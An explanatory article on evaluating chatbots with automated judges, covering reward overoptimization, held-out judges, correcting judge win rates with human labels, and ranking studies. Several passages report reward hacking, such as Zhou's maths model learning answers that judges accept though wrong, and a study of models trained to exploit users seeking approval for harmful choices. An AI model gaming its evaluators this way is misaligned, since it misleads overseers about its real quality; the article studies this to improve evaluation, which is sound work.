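| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a pairwise judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with a single-answer judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned by Nvidia | 36.4% | 8.2% |

Taken alone, these results suggest that a small model from 2024 had nearly caught up with o3, one of OpenAI's strongest models of 2025. Without the style adjustment, the chatbot trained with a pairwise judge came first on both sets of prompts, at 99.2% and 97.2%.

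GPT-4.1 was a third-party judge, but it had the same weakness that training had exposed in other judges. It is less clear how common this weakness is among judges, because OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and the gold judge. The two Qwen-based chatbots also reached different levels on the benchmark. The study had no human win rate to compare with the automatic ones, so the evidence of deception comes from the researchers' own reading of the answers.

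A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to whether training with it would raise the chatbot's gold score. The non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 for agreement with the gold judge, and the reasoning judge with 4 billion scored 85.9, on a chance-corrected scale where 100 is perfect. Yet the gold score fell in training with the non-reasoning judge and rose with the reasoning one. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) similarly found that more detailed rating scales often improved the chatbot trained with a judge but did not consistently make the judge more accurate.

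When Liu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge without access to the gold judge's reasoning, agreement hardly changed, at 85.1, but the gold score fell during chatbot training, as it had with non-reasoning judges. They conclude that detailed supervision makes a judge more effective. Another possibility is that the small judge trained with that reasoning also learned the gold judge's weaknesses, so both overrated the same answers.

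### Judges held out of training

A *held-out judge* is used only to check the results of training. Meta used its second, more general reward model in roughly this way for Llama 2-Chat. If the training judge's score rises while the held-out judge's score falls, the developer has good reason to stop training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, this check would have revealed the failures with non-reasoning judges. A rise in both scores is much weaker evidence, because both judges may make the same errors.

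Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found such blind spots on school maths questions with known answers. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on its own verdicts, and the share of answers it accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while the share that was correct stayed at 0.20. Zhou then showed the wrong answers to judges that had taken no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
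|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% | 55% |

Choosing a held-out judge from another family can help, as the Llama judge accepted the fewest wrong answers after training. But the Gemma judge, also from another family, accepted nearly all of them. Even when all three judges had to agree, more than half of the wrong answers were accepted.

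Using several judges in training was worse. When Zhou rewarded the model only for answers that all three judges accepted, the share of wrong answers that a held-out 14-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 56% to 85%. The model had learned to write wrong answers that judges in general would accept.

Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without its usual reasoning. The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers, so a more accurate model leaves less room for inflation. On a related set of questions where the model could reason, it started with an accuracy of 84%, and the gap after training was about 9 points. The risk of inflation is therefore greatest on tasks that the chatbot usually gets wrong.

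A held-out judge is also no longer independent if the developer uses it to choose which version to release. Picking the best of 20 saved versions by the judge's scores is another form of best-of-n selection, so the winner's score will tend to be too high. The developer can still choose this way, but needs a different judge, preferably people, to measure the gain.

### Fresh human labels each round

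Another safeguard is to keep updating the judge. Before each round of training, people compare answers from the current chatbot, and the developer refits the reward model to their choices, as Meta did with its weekly batches. The reward model then learns about the kinds of answer that training has started to produce.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If training covers a total distance *d* in *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model each time, the gold score becomes

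R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The gold score is βd log k higher than with a single round. With the earlier values for reinforcement learning, it is 1.8 after one round and 3.0 after two rounds covering the same total distance.

This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, because the predicted score would rise without limit. Even where it holds, refitting leaves α unchanged, so refitting doesn't remove the shrinkage caused by random errors in the judge.

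Simply collecting more labels of the same kind helps slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that a proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of log M, where *M* is the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, the gain can't exceed

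σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold scores and *p* is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If σ is 1 and *p* is 1%, the ceiling is 3.9 with 100,000 comparisons and 4.5 with a million. Dubois and colleagues paid crowdworkers about $3,000 for 10,000 comparisons in 2023. At that rate, the extra 900,000 would cost $270,000 and raise the ceiling by 14%.

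The labels in this experiment all compared answers from the starting chatbot. Labels on the trained chatbot's answers could be more useful, since they cover the answers where the reward model is most likely to be wrong, but Aouad and colleagues didn't test this. They selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a chatbot, and no people took part.

Fresh labels can correct only the errors that people notice, so they don't help once training has found answers that mislead raters.

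### Tasks with checkable answers

An answer key can show how much of a gain is real, and it can also replace the judge in training. When Zhou used the judge as the reward for the maths model, the share of answers the judge accepted rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy stayed almost the same.

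A judge can do much better on such tasks if it has to work out its own answer first. Zhou initially told the judge to recompute the solution while checking the model's answer, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2% of them, on a test of 128 questions. A similar remedy from 2023 had GPT-4 first solve a maths problem separately.

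Zhou also trained the model with a judge that solved each question without seeing the model's answer, then accepted that answer only if it matched the judge's own. Across three runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

The method depends on a judge that can solve the task. In a programming test, Zhou had a judge pick the best of 16 programs for each problem. When a weak judge with 1.7 billion parameters committed to its own solution first, the gap between its approval rate and the programs' real success rate widened from 59 to 64 points. The gap narrowed for larger judges.

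The method also needs answers that the judge can match, so it doesn't suit most open-ended requests. A developer can check a judge on maths and code, but the result is little evidence of whether training has exploited the judge's preferences in open-ended writing, such as wedding toasts.

Automatic checks can also have loopholes. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers have documented reward hacking in training both with checkable rewards and with human feedback. A program can pass every test used in training and still be wrong, so the developer needs to measure the gain with tests kept out of training.

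## How judge errors distort a win rate and how human labels correct it

Answer keys and programming tests can replace a judge only on some tasks. For open-ended requests, a developer can adjust the judge's win rate with a calibration set, the sample that both people and the judge have labelled. The adjusted figure estimates the win rate if those people had labelled every comparison, so it also reflects any mistakes they would have made.

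### From the human win rate to the reported one

With ties excluded, every comparison is a win or a loss for the candidate. Let θ be the candidate's win rate according to human verdicts. Let q1 be the chance that the judge calls a comparison a win when humans do, and q0 the chance that it calls a comparison a loss when humans do. In medical testing, these rates are called sensitivity and specificity.

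The judge can report a win because it confirmed a real one or because it misjudged a loss. The reported win rate *p* adds the two:

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0).

Suppose people would give the candidate 550 wins and 450 losses in 1,000 comparisons, so θ is 55%. Here are the results from two judges, one that errs equally in both directions and one that leans towards the candidate:

| | Even errors | Lopsided errors |
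|---|---|---|
| Chance of confirming a win (q1) | 70% | 80% |
| Chance of confirming a loss (q0) | 70% | 60% |
| Wins confirmed | 385 of 550 | 440 of 550 |
| Losses reported as wins | 135 of 450 | 180 of 450 |
| Reported win rate | 52% | 62% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 71% |

The judges are almost equally accurate, but their win rates differ by 10 points. If the baseline is the same chatbot before training, a win rate of 50% means no improvement. The true win rate is 5 points above that, but the measured lead is 2 points with even errors and 12 points with lopsided errors.

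A shrunken lead is also harder to detect. A 95% margin of error of 5 points requires about 400 comparisons, while a margin of 2 points requires about 2,400.

The size of the error is the share of false wins minus the share of missed wins:

p − θ = (1 − θ)(1 − q0) − θ(1 − q1).

If a judge is equally likely to err whichever chatbot gave the better answer, its errors always pull the win rate towards 50%. The lopsided judge in the table pulls it towards 67%, so it overstates any win rate below 67% and understates any above it. Lopsided errors can arise if the judge favours long answers and the candidate writes them, or if the judge and candidate come from the same model family. These errors depend on the pair of chatbots as well as on the judge. If the developer swapped the candidate and baseline, the same judge would have a q1 of 60% and a q0 of 80%.

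If the developer instead subtracts the old version's win rate against a rival from the new version's, and the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, then

measured gain = (q0 + q1 − 1) × true gain.

The multiplier is 0.4 for both judges in the table, so a true gain of 5 points shows up as 2 points under either. A constant bias cancels out, as family preference did in the earlier example. Errors that favor one side can inflate this kind of gain only if training changes the error rates.

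The formula also shows how GPT-4 could have given Llama 2-Chat a 60% win rate against ChatGPT when people gave it 53%. A hypothetical judge that agreed with people on 75% of Llama 2-Chat's wins and 57% of its losses would produce that gap.

### How far off a judge with high agreement can be

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) derives the worst-case error in a judge's win rate. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of comparisons, its win rate can be up to 15 points too high or too low, because all of its mistakes may favour the same side. If its errors can go in opposite directions for two chatbots, it is guaranteed to rank them correctly only if their true win rates differ by more than 30 points. To guarantee the order of two chatbots that are 2 points apart, it would need to agree with people on more than 99% of comparisons for both.

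Such bad luck is rare with real judges, but a judge can reverse a ranking if it is weaker than the models it grades. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a developer uses its answers as the key. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 10. On those 20 questions, the key marks correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct, so A scores 95 and B scores 90, although B is the better model.

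Dorner and colleagues showed this effect with GPT-4, which was 84% accurate on the multiple-choice test MMLU, and with fictitious models they made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. In a more realistic test, Llama 3 70B, which was 79% accurate, judged the ten best models on an MMLU leaderboard. The resulting ranking was badly out of order but not fully reversed.

### Why the judge's own verdicts can't reveal its bias

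A reported win rate of 62% could come from a true win rate of 55% measured by the lopsided judge, or from a true win rate of 62% measured by a perfect judge. More verdicts from the same judge would make the reported rate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

Some analysts try to estimate a judge's bias from its verdicts by adding a term for length or style to the Bradley–Terry formula. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proved that this can't work when each competing answer has its own quality score and a fixed style. Suppose the formula gives a bonus of 0.5 to every elaborate answer. If the analyst raises the bonus to 0.8 and lowers the quality score of every elaborate answer by 0.3, the predicted verdicts stay the same. The researchers confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts, where every size of bonus fitted equally well, and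 using 26 times as many comparisons didn't change the result.

A program will still produce "debiased" scores from such data, but they depend on an assumption that the analyst supplies, usually that style and quality are unrelated. Xu and colleagues tested the method on sets of 30 answers designed to meet that assumption. For five cheap, biased judges, the correction added 20 to 32 percentage points to the share of the five best answers that the method found. It made results worse on other benchmarks, where better answers also tended to be longer, because it removed some of their real advantage.

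The length and style controls on AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena have the advantage that each chatbot writes many answers of different lengths. The data can therefore show how verdicts change with length, but not whether a preference for longer or shorter answers is a bias.

A developer can measure some biases without human labels but needs trusted labels for the rest. Showing the judge each pair of responses in both orders reveals position bias. Xu and colleagues also recommend writing the same content in a terse version and an elaborate one, so that any consistent preference must come from presentation.

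### Correcting with the two error rates

If the developer knows q1 and q0, the formula for the reported win rate also works backwards. Collecting the terms in θ gives p = θ(q0 + q1 − 1) + (1 − q0), and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

This gives (0.52 − 0.30) / 0.40 = 55% with even errors and (0.62 − 0.40) / 0.40 = 55% with lopsided errors. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. It fails if q0 + q1 equals 1, because the judge is then as likely to report a win when people saw a loss as when they saw a win.

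In practice, the developer has to estimate q1 and q0 from a calibration set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that allows for this. The variance of the corrected win rate is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)².

Here *n* is the number of comparisons that only the judge labelled, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of human-judged wins and losses in the calibration set. The first term accounts for random variation in the judge's verdicts, and the other two account for uncertainty about its error rates.

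Suppose the lopsided judge labels 10,000 comparisons, and people label another 200, with 110 wins and 90 losses. A developer who treated the estimated error rates as exact would report a win rate of 55% with a margin of error of 2.4 points. The correct margin is 15.5 points, because the error rates are very uncertain and dividing by 0.4 multiplies that uncertainty by 2.5. Another 90,000 automatic verdicts would barely change the margin, since sampling error in the judge's first 10,000 already contributes little to it.

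Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena votes for six chatbots from 2023, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. In each of 100 random splits, they used 10% of the votes for calibration and compared the results with the human win rates on the rest. The raw win rates were noticeably biased for all six chatbots, and the correction brought the average bias close to zero. The 95% intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to measure most gains from training.

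The human verdicts in the calibration set also give a win rate directly. In the example, 110 wins out of 200 is 55%, with a margin of only 6.9 points, so the developer would get a more precise estimate by ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues calculated when the correction is more precise than the same number of human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on wins and losses, it must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction ever to be more precise. At 90% accuracy, the correction is more precise when the true win rate is between 17% and 83%.

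None of the seven judges tested on Arena comparisons met the condition, though stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, where agreeing with people was probably easier.

### Prediction-powered inference

The correction makes poor use of the calibration set, because it learns the judge's error rates from the human labels but ignores the human win rate. *Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same labels and doesn't need the two error rates. It takes the judge's average on many comparisons and adds the average difference between human and judge on a few:

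estimate = judge's win rate on the large set + (human win rate − judge's win rate) on the calibration set.

In the example, the lopsided judge chooses the candidate in 62% of the 10,000 comparisons. On the 200 that people also labelled, people chose the candidate 110 times (55%) and the judge chose it 124 times (62%), a difference of −7 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 62 − 7, or 55%.

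The margin of error depends on how much the difference between the human and judge labels varies across comparisons. This judge's labels differ from the human labels on 29% of comparisons, so the margin is 7.5 points, slightly wider than with human labels alone.

A tuned version avoids this problem by trusting the judge less when it is less accurate. It starts from the human win rate on the calibration set and uses the judge only to check whether that sample was unusually favourable:

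estimate = human win rate on the calibration set + λ × (judge's win rate on the large set − judge's win rate on the calibration set).

Suppose people preferred the candidate in 58% of the 200 comparisons, while the judge preferred it in 65% of them and in 62% of the large set. The judge's verdicts suggest that the sample happened to favour the candidate by 3 points. The plain method, in which λ is 1, lowers the estimate by the full 3 points to 55%. The best λ for this judge is about 0.41, which lowers the estimate by 1.2 points to 56.8%. With the best λ, the method is never less precise than human labels alone, though estimating λ from a small sample may lose a little of that advantage.

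These are the results for the lopsided judge with 10,000 automatic verdicts and 200 human labels:

| Method | Expected estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 62% | 1.0 point |
| Correction with q1 and q0 | 55% | 15.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 55% | 7.5 points |
| Human labels alone | 55% | 6.9 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 55% | 6.3 points |

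The raw verdicts look the most precise, but their interval, 61% to 63%, doesn't come near the true win rate.

### How the methods compare on real votes

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that the tuned method is the most precise of these for large samples when every verdict is a win or a loss. The plain method comes next, and the correction with q1 and q0 is the least precise. Their simulations produced the same ranking, and with a judge that was right 60% of the time, the correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned method's.

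They then used Chatbot Arena votes on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 against each of three rivals: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B. There were 414 to 494 votes per pair. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judged the same answers. The researchers used 10% of the human votes for calibration, hid the rest, and built 90% intervals for Claude's win rate. Over 1,000 random splits, they counted how often each interval contained the win rate from all the human votes, a figure known as coverage:

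| Method | Coverage | Width of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | From 0% to nearly 100% | Not comparable |
| Correction with q1 and q0 | 100% | 76–96 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | Slightly above 90% | 35–44 points |
| Tuned version | About 90% | 27–30 points |

Coverage for the raw verdicts fell to 0% in three of the six combinations of judge and rival: GPT-4o-mini on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and both judges on Qwen3. In those cases, a developer who reported the judge's win rate with an ordinary margin of error would have been wrong every time. Coverage was nearly perfect for GPT-5.2 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, where the judge's errors happened to cancel out. A developer could not tell from the raw verdicts which of these situations applied.

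The tuned method's intervals were valid but not very useful. The usual formula would give an interval about 25 points wide from the 41 to 49 human labels alone, so the judges' verdicts on the other 90% of comparisons seem to have added little or nothing.

The same data show how unreliable error rates from a small calibration set can be. In one sample, GPT-5.2 seemed to agree with the human labels on 82% of Claude's wins over Gemini 2.5 Pro and 64% of its losses. Its raw win rate for Claude was already close to the human figure of 49.6%, but correcting a raw 50% with those rates would give 30%.

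One remedy is to rule out implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* fits θ, q1 and q0 together by finding the values that make all the human and automatic labels most probable, while keeping the error rates within a range that the calibration set supports. If the judge confirmed 88 of 110 wins, for example, q1 would have to be between about 75% and 84%. This can introduce some bias, because the true rate may be outside the range, but it reduces the effect of chance. The average squared error fell by up to about 9% compared with similar methods, and by up to about 30% when the method also grouped items by the judge's confidence and fitted separate error rates to each group. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce.

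### When the calibration set has a different win rate

Lee and colleagues prefer the correction with q1 and q0 despite its wide intervals, because it can use a calibration set whose human win rate differs from that of the chatbot being tested. Suppose the developer collected the human labels on an earlier version of the chatbot that won 50% of the time. With the same error rates, the lopsided judge would have given that version 60%, which is 10 points too high. Prediction-powered inference would then subtract 10 points from the new version's 62% and report 52%, which is 3 points too low. The correction with q1 and q0 would still give 55%, because those rates don't depend on the share of wins in the calibration set.

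Chen and colleagues rank the methods on the assumption that the calibration set is a random sample of the comparisons being judged. When a developer can arrange that, the tuned method is the better choice. The correction is worth considering only for old labels, and only if the judge's error rates have stayed the same.

### Combining many noisy judges

Evaluators with several judges often keep the most accurate and drop the rest. Li (2026) argues against this in *Calibrate, Don't Curate* when human or other trusted labels are available. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the analyst can learn from the labels to reverse its verdicts. Disagreements between weak judges and the others can also show which comparisons are difficult.

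Li used four benchmarks in which the better answer was already known, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. Half the comparisons served for calibration. The method weighted each judge's vote by its accuracy on that half, then adjusted the combined probability to match how often it was right. Li compared the full panel with the five most accurate judges on the other half, using the log loss, a penalty that grows as the predicted probability of the correct answer falls:

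| Benchmark | Five most accurate judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| RewardBench | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| LLMBar | 0.014 | 0.012 |

The full panel did better on all four, but only after the final adjustment. Without it, dropping weak judges sometimes helped.

These benchmarks were easy for the calibrated panels. A loss of 0.013 corresponds to a typical probability of 98.7% for the correct answer, and 0.006 to 99.4%. Ordinary users disagree about which answer is better far more than these probabilities imply. Li measured the probability for each pair rather than a win rate between two chatbots, so the result does not show that a large panel would measure a gain more accurately. The method's theory assumes that judges err independently. The full panel kept its advantage when Li removed judges from the same family, but Arena's analysis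 of twelve judges suggested that judges from different families can also favor the same kinds of answers.

### How many human labels a judge can save

For wins and losses, the best possible saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Dorner and colleagues showed that, even with unlimited automatic verdicts, an unbiased method can do no better than multiply the effective number of human labels by

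1 / (1 − ρ²).

If the true win rate is 50% and the judge has even errors, ρ is twice its accuracy minus 1. The table shows how many human labels the developer would need alongside the judge to match the precision of 1,000 human labels alone:

| Judge's accuracy | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 960 |
| 70% | 840 |
| 80% | 640 |
| 85% | 510 |
| 90% | 360 |
| 95% | 190 |

In 2023, GPT-4 agreed with people on about 70% of decisive verdicts between closely matched chatbots. A judge with that level of agreement reduces the number of human labels needed by only 16%. Newer judges reached 79% to 85% agreement on MT-Bench, which would reduce the number by a third to a half, though MT-Bench includes chatbots of very different quality.

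The same formula leads to Dorner and colleagues' main result, that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can save at most half of the human labels. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and a judge grades 80% of the model's answers correctly. Marking every answer correct without reading it would be equally accurate. A judge that does no better than that must reject at least as many correct answers as wrong ones.

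The algebra needs four shares of the answers: *A* is correct and accepted, *B* correct but rejected, *C* wrong but accepted, and *D* wrong and rejected. The judge's accuracy is A + D and the model's is A + B, so a judge that is no more accurate than the model has D ≤ B. The squared correlation is

ρ² = (AD − BC)² / [(A + B)(C + D)(A + C)(B + D)].

If the judge does better than chance, the numerator is at most (AD)². The denominator is at least A × D × A × 2D = 2(AD)², because B is at least as large as D. So ρ² is at most one half, and the effective number of human labels can at most double.

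The reduction in human labels is usually smaller. In the example, even if the judge accepted no wrong answers, ρ² would be 0.375, and 1,000 human labels combined with the judge would give an estimate as precise as 1,600 human labels alone. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, using a judge rarely more than doubled the effective number of labels, and did so only when the best models of 2024 judged much weaker ones. Judges have improved since then, but so have the chatbots they grade, and the argument depends only on how the two compare.

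The factor-of-two limit matters most for tasks with right and wrong answers, where a new model may well be better than any available judge. In a contest between two chatbots, the candidate's "accuracy" is its win rate. If that is 55%, most judges are more accurate than the candidate, so the limit doesn't apply. The correlation between judge and human labels still limits the saving. For the lopsided judge, ρ² is 0.17, so combining 200 human labels with the judge's labels gives the same precision as about 240 human labels alone.

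### Using an old calibration on a new chatbot

All of these methods can go wrong if a developer calibrates the judge on one version of a chatbot and then uses it on the next. Training may have taught the new version to write in a way that the judge likes more than people do. Suppose that people still give the new version 55%, but the lopsided judge now confirms 85% of its wins and only 50% of its losses. The judge reports 69%. With the old error rates, the correction gives (0.69 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.40, or 73%:

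| | Old version | New version | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human verdicts | 55% | 55% | 0 points |
| Raw verdicts | 62% | 69% | 7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, old labels | 55% | 62% | 7 points |
| Correction, old error rates | 55% | 73% | 18 points |

The correction divides the change in the raw win rate by 0.4, which makes the false gain 2.5 times as large. The resulting 73% is further from the truth than the judge's own figure, even though a developer might report it as "human-calibrated".

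Chen and colleagues' estimates suggest that error rates vary with the chatbots being compared. GPT-5.2 confirmed 82% of Claude's wins over Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 64% of its wins over Qwen3. But each pair had fewer than 50 labelled comparisons, so chance could explain much of the difference.

Checking whether an old calibration still holds can take as many human labels as starting again. To reliably detect a fall in q0 from 60% to 50%, a developer would need nearly 400 human-judged losses for each version, which means about 850 comparisons per version. Those 850 human labels on the new version would be enough to estimate its win rate directly, with a margin of error of 3.4 points. Collecting a fresh random sample of labels for each new version and using the tuned method therefore makes more sense than testing whether the old error rates still apply.

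The labels used to estimate a judge's errors also need to be separate from any that the developer used to improve it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. After its prompt was tuned on 15 code directories, the judge matched the reference rating on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set includes the original 15, as the description suggests, the judge matched about 41% of the other 39.

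Overfitting is the likely explanation, but the 80% comes from only 12 matches out of 15, so some of it could be luck. Senior engineers rated those 15 directories, while a model calibrated to their ratings labelled the other 39, so part of the drop may also reflect errors in the model's labels. Still, a developer who relied on the tuning result would have greatly overestimated how well the judge matched the reference ratings.

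Some researchers use a judge only to track change, which avoids the problem of absolute accuracy. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 small models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted approval for harmful choices. GPT-4.1-mini scored how far each response exploited such users. To check the judge, the three researchers rated 150 responses without seeing its scores or which model had written each response. The judge's rankings agreed with those of the other raters about as well as a human rater's did (average rank correlation of 0.83, against 0.82 for a human). But in two of the three settings, the judge rated the responses as less harmful than the researchers did. They concluded that it could track relative changes during training, but that its absolute scores did not show how safe the responses were.

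This is reasonable if the judge underrates harm by the same amount throughout training. If its scores are always 1 point too low, a rise from 3 to 6 appears as 2 to 5, and the measured change is correct. If training produces subtler harm that the judge underrates by 2 points, the same rise appears as 2 to 4, which is too small. The validation sample covered all 11 models and a wide range of scores, but the reported agreement combines early and late responses, so it can't rule out such a shift. Nearly all 150 responses were also to users who wanted approval, although the study's main measure compares responses to these users with responses to users who did not. To validate a judge for measuring change, a developer needs enough human labels from both before and after training to compare the judge's errors.

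## Whether conclusions survive a change of judge

Developers often have no human labels for the chatbots they want to compare, but they can repeat the comparison with a different judge and see whether the conclusion holds. This takes little effort, though two judges may agree because they make the same mistakes.

### How a ranking can survive wrong verdicts

Suppose people give chatbots A, B and C win rates of 60%, 50% and 40% against the same baseline. Two judges each agree with people on 65% of comparisons, and their mistakes are random. Under either judge, A's win rate is 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35, or 53%, while B's is 50% and C's is 47%. With enough prompts, both judges rank the chatbots correctly, although they agree with each other on only 54.5% of comparisons (0.65² + 0.35²).

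The chatbots' ranking stays the same only if the judge's mistakes don't favour one chatbot. Suppose a judge is biased toward C's style and gives it 8 extra wins in every 100 comparisons. C's win rate rises to 55%, which moves it from last place to first. Yet the judge's agreement with people falls by at most 8 points on C's answers, and by less than 3 points on average across the three chatbots.

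A judge with the same error rates for every chatbot can still rank them wrongly if it uses three or more score levels, according to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), a theoretical study of such rankings. If the judge only marks answers as acceptable or not, constant error rates preserve the ranking as long as the judge does better than chance.

For example, suppose an answer can be bad (0), fair (1) or good (2). Half of chatbot A's answers are good and half are bad, so its true average is 1.0. Chatbot B's answers are 90% fair and 10% bad, so its true average is 0.9. A judge that recognises good and bad answers but marks half of all fair ones as good would give A 1.0 and B 1.35. The judge applies the same standard to both chatbots, but it overrates only B because A has no fair answers.

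### JuStRank

Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested how well judges rank whole chatbots. They took the answers of 63 chatbots to the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard and had eight reward models score them. They also had ten general language models judge the answers, each in four ways:

- giving a score from 0 to 100
- choosing one of five labels, from "Very Bad" to "Very Good"
- answering yes or no to whether the response was good, with the probability of "yes" as the score
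- comparing the response with one from an older GPT-4.

This made 48 judges and about 1.5 million scores. The researchers then compared each judge's ranking with Chatbot Arena's ranking on hard English prompts. They used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. These are some of the ten best judges:

| Judge | Method | Kendall's τ with the human ranking |
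|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | Five labels | 0.83 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Reward model | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | Comparison with GPT-4 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Score from 0 to 100 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Probability of "yes" | 0.78 |

A τ of 0.83 means the judge puts about 8.5% of pairs in the wrong order, or roughly 145 pairs among the 59 chatbots that also had Arena results. The table shows each model's best result over several ways of scoring and averaging, so a developer who picked a method in advance would probably do a little worse. The choice of method affected the ranking nearly as much as the choice of model.

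Some reward models with 8 billion parameters were as good at ranking chatbots as language models many times their size. Judges that did better on RewardBench, which tests single verdicts, were not always better at ranking. Gera and colleagues say this may be because developers tuned newer reward models too closely to RewardBench.

A judge can also rank chatbots correctly and still exaggerate the gaps between them. Where people gave one chatbot a win rate of about 80% over another, Llama 3.1 405B tended to give it more than 90%. The researchers call such judges decisive and describe them with a curve that has a single parameter, α. If α is 1, the judge's win rates match the human ones, and higher values push them towards 0% and 100%. If α is 2, a human win rate *w* becomes

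3w² − 2w³.

This turns 80% into 90% and 60% into 65%. A chatbot whose score rose from 50% to 60% with human judges would show a gain of 15 points instead of 10.

The judges may give more extreme win rates than human voters because they are more consistent. Random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%, and human votes contain them too, along with differences in taste. The judges may also rely on surface features that distinguish strong chatbots. Gera and colleagues could not determine which explanation was right.

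Decisive judges tended to rank the chatbots more accurately (a correlation of 0.55 with τ), and judges with larger biases for or against particular chatbots tended to rank them less accurately (−0.56). Many judges had the same biases, so a developer who replaced one with another would often have repeated the mistake. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, often ranking it first. GPT-4-0613 was 27th in the human ranking but had a median rank of 38 among the judges.

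Some of this apparent bias could arise because the Arena votes and the automatic verdicts covered different prompts. The benchmark also included chatbots of very different quality, which makes a high rank correlation easier to achieve. In *The Progress Illusion*, Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) object that such tests differ from how developers use judges, and they test judges on chatbots closer in ability.

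### Good average agreement, poor choices

In best-of-n sampling, the judge chooses among several answers to one prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* shows that a common check on judges can miss a weakness at this task. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, which a developer might consider good enough.

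Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts. The prompt averages accounted for 74% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81% in the reference scores. If all the answers to one prompt are poor and all the answers to another are good, a judge's scores can correlate with the reference scores even if the judge can't pick out the best answer to either one. The correlation fell to 0.27 when the study compared only each score's deviation from its prompt average.

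To measure the effect on choices, the study calculated *recovery*, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice).

Suppose four answers have quality scores of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Choosing at random would score 0.74 on average, and choosing the best would score 0.90. GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the gap between random and best choice, which in this example would mean choosing answers that score about 0.78 on average. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing.

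Ties were a major cause, as GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in about two-thirds of pairs. Recovery in choosing between two answers rose from 21.1% to 61.2% when GPT-5 compared them directly. Some of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which raised both figures, and direct comparison didn't always help in stricter tests with four answers.

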